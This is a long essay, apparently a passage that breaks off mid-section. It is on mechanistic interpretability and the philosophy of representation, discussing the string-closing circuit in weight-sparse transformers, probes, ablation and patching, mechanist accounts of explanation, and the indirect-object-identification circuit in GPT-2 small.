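# What circuits found inside neural networks show about what their parts represent

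## Circuits, components and the claim that they represent something

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs by studying their internal parts. The name goes back to Chris Olah and the Circuits thread, a series of articles about image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. As Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, the approach and its name then moved into research on language models. Researchers in the field typically pick one behaviour, find a small group of parts that produces it (a circuit), and describe in words what each part does, such as a neuron that detects quotation marks or one that represents how deeply a list is nested.

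Such a description combines a claim about cause and effect inside the network with a claim about what a part represents. Experiments settle the causal claim more easily, and it is not obvious how far a good circuit supports the claim about representation.

### How a transformer computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations, the numbers that the neurons and layers compute, vary. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 activations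 on any given input, which define a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A direction in this activation space is a fixed combination of neurons, such as a lot of neuron 12 minus a little of neuron 305.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Every token position has its own list of numbers, which starts as a code for the token and grows by addition as the layers do their work. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it. If h is the stream on arrival at a block of the network, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

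h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next block. Because everything is added, the stream at any depth equals the starting code plus the contributions of all the parts so far, and researchers can examine those contributions one by one.

The attention part consists of several parallel heads, which move information between positions. From the stream, a head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can draw on. It averages the values, giving more weight to positions whose keys better match the query, then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part applies an ordinary layer of neurons to each position separately. Researchers say that heads and MLPs "read from" and "write to" the stream, but these terms refer only to multiplying by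 a matrix and adding the result, and imply nothing about representation.

### A circuit with twelve nodes

A component is any part of a network that a researcher picks out for study, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in activation space. A circuit is a subset of these components and the connections between them that supposedly produces a given behaviour. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a subgraph of the network's whole graph of computations. One well-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification, in which many attention heads interact.

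Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace. One of their 20 test tasks is closing a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it to a fixed standard with every other node switched off. Each node is a single neuron or a single channel into or out of an attention head or the residual stream. For closing strings, the smallest set they found had 12 nodes joined by 9 edges.

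The circuit works in two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron, which Gao and colleagues call a "quote detector", has a positive activation on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second, the "quote type classifier", is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The head's query at the end of the string is constant, so most of the attention weight goes to the opening mark, where the key is high, and the head copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

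### Probes, ablations and swapped activations

The evidence for stories like this comes from a few standard techniques. One is the probe, a separate and usually simple model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, researchers might record a language model's activations on thousands of words and train a classifier to pick out the nouns. If it succeeds on new words, the activations carry information about part of speech. Its accuracy depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the network, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses at length.

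Ablation means removing or neutralising a component's output to see what changes. Gao and colleagues did this by freezing nodes at their average activation over the training data. The model could still do the task when they froze every node outside the circuit, but its performance dropped sharply when they froze only the few nodes in the circuit.

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal state with the value it takes on another input. For example, while the model processes a string that opened with a double quotation mark, the researcher could give the classifier neuron the value it had on a single-quoted string. If the account above is right, the model should now close with a single mark. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Copying a state from a normal run into a corrupted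 one tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both can be more telling than an ablation, because the researcher predicts a particular change in the output, whereas an ablation may show only that something got worse.

### Vehicles, contents and the word "feature"

Such experiments always manipulate something inside the network, whereas "double quotation mark" names something in the text. Philosophers of mind call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The philosopher Iwan Williams recommended this distinction to interpretability researchers in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, using a map as one example. The lines on the paper are the vehicle, and the territory is the content. In the string circuit, the candidate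 vehicle is the activation of the classifier neuron, and the candidate content is the fact that the string opened with a double quotation mark.

Williams's complaint was about the word "feature", which interpretability papers use both for parts of a network and for what those parts represent. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which makes a feature part of the network. Elsewhere in the same paper, the features are parts of a dog that the network recognises. *Curve Detectors*, from the same series, describes features as "tracking articulable properties of images", so there the features are in the network and the properties they track are in the images. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined a feature as something that would get a dedicated neuron in a large enough model. That seems to make a feature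 what the neuron represents, yet they also call features directions in activation space.

Some of this is harmless, but it can mislead in sentences like "the model has an honesty feature", which could mean either that somebody found a direction with certain effects or that the model distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. These claims need different evidence. A researcher can be sure that a network responds to curves without knowing which neurons are responsible, and can also find a well-behaved direction but be quite wrong about what it tracks. One reader commented on Williams's post that the usage was probably too established to change, and that a subtler confusion was between features found by their local statistics and features found by their effect on the whole computation.

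Researchers often speak of directions partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A direction that combines many neurons sometimes has a clearer interpretation than any one of them. Sparse training only partly solves the problem of polysemanticity. When Gao and colleagues checked their nodes against the full range of training data, some but not all kept a single interpretation.

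### Loose and strict senses of "representation"

"Representation" has a similar problem. In machine learning, the word commonly covers any pattern of activations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes this as the least restrictive of three levels of usage. At this level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, even if nothing uses that information, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The two stricter levels require that the information be useful or in a usable format, or that the system actually use it.

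In the strict sense, which is the usual one in philosophy, a representation is an internal state whose function is to carry information about something so that the system can act on it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues adopt a sense of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) and suspect that machine learning researchers had this sense in mind when they borrowed the word. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions. For example, Harding defends the requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it.

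The loose sense lets a computer scientist study whether a layer keeps the information a task needs and discards the rest, without first settling a debate about meaning. Baker and colleagues insist that the more demanding levels are not more correct for being demanding. But the loose sense doesn't allow a representation to be wrong. Their example is someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. We can call those states wrong only if we suppose that they have a function they are failing to perform.

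Problems arise when evidence gathered under the loose sense is used to support a conclusion in the strict one. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) find this in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. These similarities are facts about activations, and Landau and Keren argue that they leave open what, if anything, the activations represent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish different inferences, but they use "represented" in the loose sense, for information that is merely decodable. They state this usage, so it is clear within their paper, but a sentence quoted on its own could easily mislead.

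### Five claims about one component

With the terms in place, it is possible to spell out what somebody might mean by saying that a component stands for a property P:

1. The component affects the behaviour.
2. It performs a certain operation.
3. It carries information about P.
4. The network uses that information.
5. The component represents P, in the strict sense.

The claims get stronger if each one is added to those before it. Taken separately, neither the earlier nor the later claims always imply the others. For example, a component can carry information without affecting anything. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. A published circuit usually supports the first claims on the list directly. The later ones need more experiments, and the last also needs philosophical argument.

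Ablation is the obvious way to test whether a circuit affects behaviour, but ablating a whole circuit does not show that each node matters. Gao and colleagues broke the string task by freezing all of the circuit's nodes together. Their automatic search did leave in a few nodes with negligible effect, which they removed by hand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that ablating a circuit establishes an effect for that kind of ablation on the prompts tested, but does not establish that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

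Ablation also doesn't show what operation a component performs. Freezing either the quote detector or the type classifier could stop the model from closing strings correctly, although the detector marks where to look and the classifier supplies what to copy. To tell such roles apart, Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions from the proposed operation and testing them. A successful prediction is much better evidence for an operation than an ablation score, and Gao and colleagues give a good example from another circuit, which decides whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two. An attention head in that circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If it really computes an average, longer lists should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. They did so in both the pruned circuit and the full model, and longer lists also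 caused mistakes in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

Whether a component carries information about P is often the easiest of the five to check. For the classifier neuron, we can look at the sign of its activation, and in less clear cases we can use a probe. But a positive result establishes very little. Joshi and colleagues take the example of activations that predict whether a model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but they explicitly deny that it shows the model represents refusal there.

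A component can affect the behaviour and carry information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the quote detector were slightly more active on double marks than on single ones. A probe could then read the type of mark off the detector, and freezing the detector would ruin performance on the task. But the head would be using the detector only to find the right position, and would be getting the type from the other neuron, the classifier. An interchange intervention could reveal this, because swapping the detector's values between a double-quoted and a single-quoted string should leave the closing mark unchanged, while swapping the classifier's should flip it. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes with patching experiments, so the claim that the network uses the information is fairly well supported for this small circuit, though such claims often have less evidence for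 circuits in large models.

Even if every swap comes out as predicted, the claim that the classifier neuron represents P remains open. The neuron's activation might mean that the string opened with a double mark, that the current token contains one, or perhaps that one should come at the end. These go together on the task, so the swaps can't distinguish between them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes that, at least in some cases, a component's causal role settles its content, provided that the network's inputs and outputs already have content. That is a substantial condition for a model trained only on Python code. Representation in the strict sense also requires a job as well as a content, so anyone who makes the claim must explain what would give a neuron a job.

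## What a mechanistic explanation says, and what it leaves out

Biologists explain how nerve cells signal or how cells make proteins by taking the system apart, working out what each part does, and showing how the parts together produce the result. A description of a circuit is the same kind of explanation. From the 1990s on, philosophers of science called the new mechanists developed a theory of such explanations, in reaction to an older view that explaining something means deriving it from a law of nature. Their theory gives a standard for what the description of a circuit should contain. It also lets us ask whether a system could have a description that fully meets this standard and still not represent anything.

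### Parts and what they do

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from some starting conditions to an end state. Entities are things, and activities are what the things do. One of their examples is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. A wave of positive charge repels a positively charged spiral in the protein, which turns and opens a pore. Other sections of the protein bend into the pore, and their charges let only sodium ions through. The ions flowing in make the inside of the cell more positive. Machamer and colleagues want a complete explanation to run from start to finish like this. If someone draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity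 is.

The string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found fits this pattern well. Its entities are neurons and an attention head, and their activities are arithmetic operations such as averaging values. The mechanism starts from the string's tokens and ends with a higher score for one kind of closing mark.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), speak of parts and operations instead. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, since they want to include the parts that an operation changes as well as those that carry it out. In the heart, the chambers actively contract and relax, while the blood passively changes place. They also hold that a mechanism must perform a function.

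Later definitions require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, which Stuart Glennan and others proposed and many mechanists now accept. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. A mechanism need not work regularly, because some work only once, or have a function, because some serve no purpose. The greenhouse effect, one of the encyclopedia's examples, is a mechanism in this sense. Sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. This explains why the planet is warm, even though the gases do not have the function of warming it.

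All these definitions include organisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on mechanistic explanation contrasts a pile of sand with a clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two grains makes no difference, whereas swapping two parts of a clock will probably stop it. Transformers contain examples of both. If five heads each directly raise the score of the same next token, their effects add up like the masses of the grains (again leaving out the rescaling step). In the string circuit, by contrast, the head multiplies a weight that depends on the quote detector by a value that depends on the type classifier. The two neurons can't trade places, and neither is useful for this task without the other.

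### Levels and sketches

Mechanisms usually contain other mechanisms. The opening of a sodium channel is a step in changing the voltage at a nerve ending, which is a step in passing a signal to another cell. An explanation has to stop at some level, and Machamer and colleagues observe that researchers in each field stop at parts they find unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, without going into quantum physics. Interpretability researchers stop at additions and multiplications, and seldom ask how a chip carries them out. Above that level, they can study neurons, learned directions or whole circuits. Hu and colleagues point out that these studies describe the same computation at different scales, so they need not conflict.

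A mechanism sketch is a description of a mechanism with gaps in it. Machamer and colleagues give the example of a diagram of protein synthesis that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953. It showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the assembly took place, but it included nothing that could put the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. A mechanism schema also leaves out details, but biologists can fill them in with known parts and activities, as they now can with "DNA to RNA to protein".

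In 1954 James Watson tried to fill the gap by suggesting that RNA had holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid fitted into its own kind of hole. This mechanism was clear but wrong. Most of the RNA in cells is in the structures that assemble proteins, and this RNA turned out to be very similar in species with very different DNA, so it was unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes. Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible without being correct. The same danger exists for circuits, because a name like "quote type classifier" makes a circuit easy to follow even if the name is wrong.

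A full explanation must be correct and leave no gaps above the level where the field stops explaining, but it need not include every detail. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* reviews a long dispute on this point. David Kaplan and Craver proposed that a model explains more when more of its variables correspond to real parts and causes. Critics took them to be asking for as much detail as possible, but Kaplan and Craver replied that they meant only relevant detail. By this standard, a paper that lists the attention heads a behaviour depends on, but doesn't describe what they compute, gives only a sketch of an explanation.

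### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Something can be inside a system without being part of its mechanism. *Parts and resources* gives the example of a wombat that crawls into an engine compartment and falls asleep. The engine and the wombat may affect each other, but the wombat is not a component of the engine.

Craver's solution, from his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, is a test called mutual manipulability. Take a system S that does ψ, and a part X of it that does φ. We have good grounds for counting X's φ-ing as a component of the mechanism if

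1. some intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing, and
2. some intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Jamming a heart valve changes how the heart pumps, and making the heart pump harder, for example through exercise, changes how the valve moves. The effect runs only one way when a wombat is asleep beside a car engine. Starting the engine warms the wombat, but waking the wombat doesn't affect the engine, provided the animal stays clear of the moving parts.

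Interpretability researchers run both halves of this test, usually without calling it that. They intervene on a part by ablating it, and they change the task or the input to see whether the part changes. The type classifier passes both halves, since freezing the circuit ruins performance and changing the opening mark flips the sign of the neuron's activation. A component that varies with the input but makes no difference when removed fails the first half, like the wombat, however accurately a probe can read something off it.

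The result depends on which inputs the researcher compares. In the string circuit, the attention head's query at the end of the string is the same whether a single or double quotation mark opened the string. A researcher who compares only single-quoted with double-quoted strings will therefore find that the query fails the second condition, even though the head could not attend to the opening mark without that query.

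The test can also include things that are not part of the mechanism. Blood flow in the brain increases during mental arithmetic, and cutting it off would stop the arithmetic, but blood flow is not a step in the calculation. Rescaling in a transformer is similar, since it varies with the input and removing it would damage almost any behaviour. Passing the test is therefore evidence that a component matters, but doesn't show what it contributes.

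Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) objected that the test is incoherent. In the theory of causation that Craver relied on, an experiment on whether A affects B has to change A without affecting B by any other route. But the pumping of a heart consists of the movements of its parts, so changing the pumping already involves changing some of the parts. An intervention like this, which changes the whole and its parts at once, is called "fat-handed", and it can't show that one affects the other. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini later used this difficulty as the basis for a rival account, proposing that if no intervention can separate a phenomenon from certain parts, the best explanation is that the phenomenon consists of what those parts do.

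Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 by reinterpreting the experiments. On their view, researchers change the input to the mechanism and observe the part, rather than intervening on the whole as such. In a matching experiment, they change the part and observe the output. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and together they are evidence that the part lies causally between input and output. A diagram in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly shows a mechanism's components mediating between its inputs and outputs.

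This reply works especially well for neural networks. A researcher changes the prompt and records an activation, then overwrites the activation and records the output. Neither experiment requires assuming that the whole acts on its parts. But both must involve the same change in the activation. Otherwise, researchers would wrongly conclude that the model uses the quote detector imagined earlier, which is slightly more active on double marks, to choose between single and double marks. An interchange intervention avoids this mistake.

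### Applying the account to neural networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that sufficiently complex networks are best studied as biologists study organisms. Much work on explainable AI develops a separate method for each need, such as a tool that lists which input features most influenced a single decision. Kästner and Crook doubt that such results, taken together, will ever provide an understanding of the whole system. They recommend coordinating several strategies from the life sciences: decomposition, which breaks a behaviour into simpler functions; localisation, which assigns each function to a part; and recomposition, which rebuilds the system from what one has learned.

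Their main case is the work of Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The circuit spans five early layers and has around 50,000 parameters. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to, and traced the weights from the curve detectors back to the input. They found that simple edge filters feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were responding only to particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a fresh network by hand to follow the same design, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones.

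Kästner and Crook consider the last step a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It is much harder to pass than a check on whether the labels look plausible. However, it shows most directly that the proposed design is enough to produce these responses. Different designs can sometimes give similar results, so the claim that the trained network works the same way also depends on the tracing of its weights.

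CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to images of things and to written words, which made this mistake easy to explain and further ones easy to predict. For this, they only needed to know what the neurons responded to and how they affected the output.

Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends the same three strategies and adds an example of decomposition from Anthropic. Researchers there decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, here meaning directions in activation space. A human evaluator, who did not know which were which, found the features considerably easier to interpret than the neurons.

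Rabiza also asks whether a neural network is a mechanism at all. A strict mechanist wants an account of the physical parts, but a network is a mathematical description, and the computer running it normally has no separate physical object for each neuron. Rabiza answers that analyses of networks are mechanism sketches that deliberately leave out the hardware. By that standard, even the string circuit is only a sketch. This seems stricter than necessary, since biologists are allowed to end their explanations at molecules. If nothing about a behaviour depends on the chip, an explanation can reasonably end at the arithmetic.

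Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the account into a definition of the field. Explanations in mechanistic interpretability, they propose, are

- model-level: they explain the network itself, rather than a larger system that adds things like sampling or tool use;
- ontic: they refer to real entities, rather than just offering useful rules of thumb;
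- causal-mechanistic: they trace a continuous chain from cause to effect;
- falsifiable: evidence could prove them wrong.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. A description that predicted every closing quotation mark could still have intermediate steps that don't match those activations.

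Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanation with telic explanation, which appeals to a purpose. Their example is explaining the heart by saying that it is for pumping blood. Leaving out purpose complicates claims about representation, because a representation in the strict sense has a function, and an explanation that gives only the causal chain doesn't identify anything's function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do say that networks compute over representations, but they don't derive this from their four conditions. Their criteria for when activations represent a property are separate and come from Harding.

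### A mechanism that represents nothing

The heart, Bechtel and Abrahamsen's introductory example, meets the mechanists' standard well. It has four chambers that contract and relax, and four valves that stop blood from flowing backwards. The parts have to be in the right places, and the contractions have to come at the right times. The components meet the test of mutual manipulability, and they lie causally between the blood coming in and the blood going out. Each part is itself a mechanism, and the heart belongs to a larger one, the circulatory system. Surgeons can even replace a heart with an artificial pump, which is a fairly severe test of our understanding.

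A complete explanation of how the heart pumps need not mention what any part of it represents. Heart rate may represent excitement in a loose sense, but carrying that information is not the heart's function. So we can fully explain how an organised set of parts produces a phenomenon even if none of the parts is a representation in the strict sense. We therefore can't conclude that a component represents something just because it belongs to a circuit, even if the account of the circuit is complete and correct.

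The greenhouse effect shows that a mechanism need not have a function. The heart has a function, but it is to pump blood, not to carry information. To show that a component represents something, we would need to show both that it has a function and that its function is to carry information about that thing.

The argument needs only one example of a mechanism without representations. The heart may not be a good one, because the electrical signals from its pacemaker, which time its contractions, perhaps do represent something. A bicycle pump would work instead. The argument also doesn't show that circuits in neural networks lack representations. Kästner and Crook write that whether language models represent the world arguably depends on their internal structure. That can be true even if a description of the structure isn't enough to establish whether they do.

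Some definitions in interpretability obscure this gap. Barez and colleagues allow the nodes of a circuit to be "representational units", such as features, as well as computational components like attention heads. Anyone who draws a circuit with representational units as nodes has called them representational before running any experiment on the circuit. Williams and colleagues observe that explaining a network in terms of features already means viewing it in terms of representations, so calling the features representational can hardly count as a finding.

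*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations as abstractions of circuits. Roughly, a network has such a representation if a simpler causal model preserves the circuit's cause-and-effect relations, and if the state of each layer is enough to identify the circuit's output. This definition is practical because the number of possible representations grows only quadratically with depth, while the number of possible circuits grows much faster. But a heart also has simpler causal models that preserve its causal relations, so under a similar definition, the filling of a chamber might well "represent" the beat that follows. The definition is useful for comparing networks, but it uses "representation" loosely.

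### Are computing mechanisms different?

The obvious reply is that a neural network, unlike a heart, computes. A heart has to move blood or some other fluid, so a description of a heart can't do its job. A computation can run on electronic chips, on gears or on paper, because all that matters is that its states differ from one another in the right ways and change according to the right rule. Similarly, the type classifier neuron's role in the circuit depends on its numerical value, not on what the computer uses to store that value. Perhaps, then, being part of a computing mechanism is enough to make something a representation. Many philosophers have agreed with Jerry Fodor's slogan that there is no computation without representation.

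The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that computing mechanisms are special but denies that they must represent anything. On his account, which Rabiza applies to deep learning, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule, where the physical make-up of the states doesn't matter. (He calls these states vehicles, without implying that they have content.) Take a machine that reverses strings of letters, turning AAB into BAA. We can state exactly what it computes and explain how it works without assuming that the letters mean anything. If it breaks down and writes ABA, it has made an error without misrepresenting anything. If Piccinini is right, even conclusive evidence that a circuit computes something would not show that it represents anything.

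Piccinini's opponents can point to cases where the physical facts don't seem to determine which function a system computes. For example, an electronic gate might output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If we read high as "true", the gate computes AND. If we read low as "true", the output is "true" whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. On this view, we have to know what the voltages mean before we can say which function the gate computes. Piccinini can answer that the rule relating the voltages is the same in both cases, and that this rule is all we need to identify the computation.

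Whichever side wins this argument, finding a computation in a circuit doesn't by itself establish content. If computation doesn't require content, finding a computation leaves open whether there is any. If computation does require content, researchers have to establish the content to know what the circuit computes, so they can't use the computation as independent evidence for the content. Researchers could still argue that a description with contents explains the behaviour better than one without, but they would have to compare the two descriptions and not just describe the mechanism.

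Bishop and Nasuto (2026) go further in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that which computation a physical system performs always depends on an observer's choices, such as where to draw its boundaries and which of its states to treat as the same, and that finding a mechanism gives its internal states no significance of their own. They are arguing against the idea that computation could produce consciousness, which is a different question from what a network's parts represent. Their point about choices is fair, but it has less force for a trained network than for an arbitrary physical object, because engineers have already specified the network's inputs, outputs and arithmetic. An interpretation that predicts the effects of interventions also has support that an arbitrary one lacks, though more than one interpretation may predict them.

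There is a better argument that the classifier neuron is unlike a heart valve. A valve responds to the pressure of the blood around it at that moment, but the model has to choose a closing mark many tokens after the opening one. It chooses correctly because the classifier's activation preserves the difference between the two kinds of mark. Preserving a difference until it has an effect is not obviously enough to make the activation stand in for the earlier mark, which would be something like a representation's job, because a combination lock does the same with the numbers that someone dials. The philosopher William Ramsey has raised this worry about many supposed representations, which he thinks merely pass on causes.

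## How a component's role depends on what it works with

Whether the classifier neuron stands in for an opening quotation mark or merely passes on its effect depends partly on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's activation, and so on the neuron's role, which is what it contributes to the phenomenon given the other components it works with. Roles are hard to establish because a component can do the same thing but have a different role when its neighbours are different, and it can also change what it does when a researcher removes one of them.

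### Three descriptions of one part

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, criticised the idea that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. If the function of the heart is to circulate blood, that may seem to explain why vertebrates have hearts. But an artificial pump also circulates blood, so we can't deduce a heart from the circulation. It doesn't help to add that a part must be necessary for the effect, because your left kidney has the function of removing waste from your blood even though the right one could manage alone. Cummins concluded that a function helps to explain what the containing system does. In the definition that followed, x functions as a φ in a system S, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to ψ, exactly when

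1. x is capable of φ-ing in S, and
2. A adequately explains S's capacity to ψ, in part by citing x's capacity to φ in S.

For the heart, φ-ing is pumping blood, S is the circulatory system, and ψ-ing is delivering oxygen and nutrients to the tissues. The definition does not require the heart to be indispensable.

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, pointed out an ambiguity in this account. The heart's function could be what it can do, or the place of that ability in the larger system. Craver distinguished three ways of describing what a part does. An isolated description, such as "the heart contracts", leaves out everything beyond the part's boundary. A constitutive description covers what happens inside the part, such as the muscle cell contractions that add up to a heartbeat. A contextual description says how the activity fits into the containing mechanism, and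 only this one gives the part's role. The heart can contract by itself, but it needs blood to expel and suitably connected veins and arteries to circulate it. Similarly, someone may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine.

A component's role in this sense depends on what we want to explain. Heart sounds contribute nothing to circulation, but they have a role in diagnosis. A role also doesn't have to be beneficial, since cholesterol has one in heart attacks. Craver nevertheless treated the levels of a mechanism as real features of the world. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues in response that if roles depend on our perspective, the levels must too. Interpretability researchers can accept either view, because they always define a circuit relative to a behaviour they have chosen to study.

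### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 sentences of this kind from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher logit (its raw score for a possible next token) than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56. The researchers traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

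The computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and output information about its position. Two other classes of heads produce a similar result in two steps. Previous token heads at "went" attend one token back and add information about "John" to the stream. Induction heads at the second "John" can then attend to "went" because it came after the same name.

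Induction heads were already well known from simpler tasks. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head attends to "B" and raises its score as the next token. In this circuit, the heads' output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John" and a sign that the name has occurred before. Ordinary copying wouldn't help, because after the second "John" it would favour "went". Wang and colleagues confirmed that the two main induction heads attend and copy in the familiar way on random repeated tokens, but they did not work out how the heads produce the pointer.

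The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") act next. At the final token, "to", they attend to the second "John" and copy information about the repeated name to that position. The name mover heads, also at the final token, raise the score of whichever name in the sentence they attend to. They usually attend to "Mary" because of what the S-inhibition heads added to the stream.

The remaining two classes are negative and backup name movers. Negative name movers attend to names as name movers do but lower the names' scores, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so limits the penalty for its mistakes. Backup name movers normally contribute little to the answer, but they take over if someone removes the name movers.

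Wang and colleagues found all this by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They took one head's output from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names and fed it into the original run along a single route, such as into the name movers' queries alone. All other heads kept their original outputs up to that point. If this greatly reduced the right name's lead, the head mattered through that route.

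They then tested what each class does. For the name movers, they calculated from the weights what a head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the name movers, described in isolation, copy the names they attend to. It doesn't yet explain how the model gets the answer right, because a head that copies whatever it attends to would copy "John" just as well.

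The S-inhibition heads make the difference. When Wang and colleagues patched the route from these four heads into the name movers' queries, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". To find out what the S-inhibition heads were passing on, they replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Some of these changed which name was repeated, some swapped the positions of the two names, and some did both. With everything normal, the right name's lead was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 if the output pointed to the wrong name but the right position, and to −0.99 if it pointed to the right name but the wrong position. If both were wrong, it was −3.16, and the name movers copied "John". The results roughly fit

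lead ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p and t are 1 if the information about the position and about the name (the token) is correct, and −1 if it is inverted. The S-inhibition heads therefore tell apart the two names mainly by place, and a sentence can go wrong even though every name mover is still copying faithfully.

Described in isolation, an S-inhibition head attends to the second "John" and adds a certain vector at the end of the sentence. The vector inhibits because the name movers respond to it by attending less to "John", and it helps the right answer because they raise the scores of the names they attend to. If they lowered those scores, the same vector would favour "John". The negative name movers do lower scores, and according to Wang and colleagues they otherwise share the properties of name movers. If the S-inhibition heads also steer them towards "Mary", the same output raises the right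 answer's score through the name movers and lowers it through the negative name movers.

### Queries, keys and values

This dependence follows from the arithmetic of attention. Write x_i for the stream at position i. Leaving out rescaling, a head's output at position j is

z_j = Σ_i a_ji V x_i

where V is a fixed matrix and the attention weights a_ji come from match scores s_ji = (Q x_j) · (K x_i), using two more fixed matrices, Q for queries and K for keys. Now suppose that an earlier head has added a vector u to the stream at position j. The match scores become

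s_ji = (Q x_j) · (K x_i) + (Q u) · (K x_i)

The second term is the earlier head's influence on where the later head attends. It contains Q and K, which belong to the later head. If Qu is zero, u has no effect on this head's queries, though it might strongly affect another head with a different Q. So knowing u exactly isn't enough to tell us what it does.

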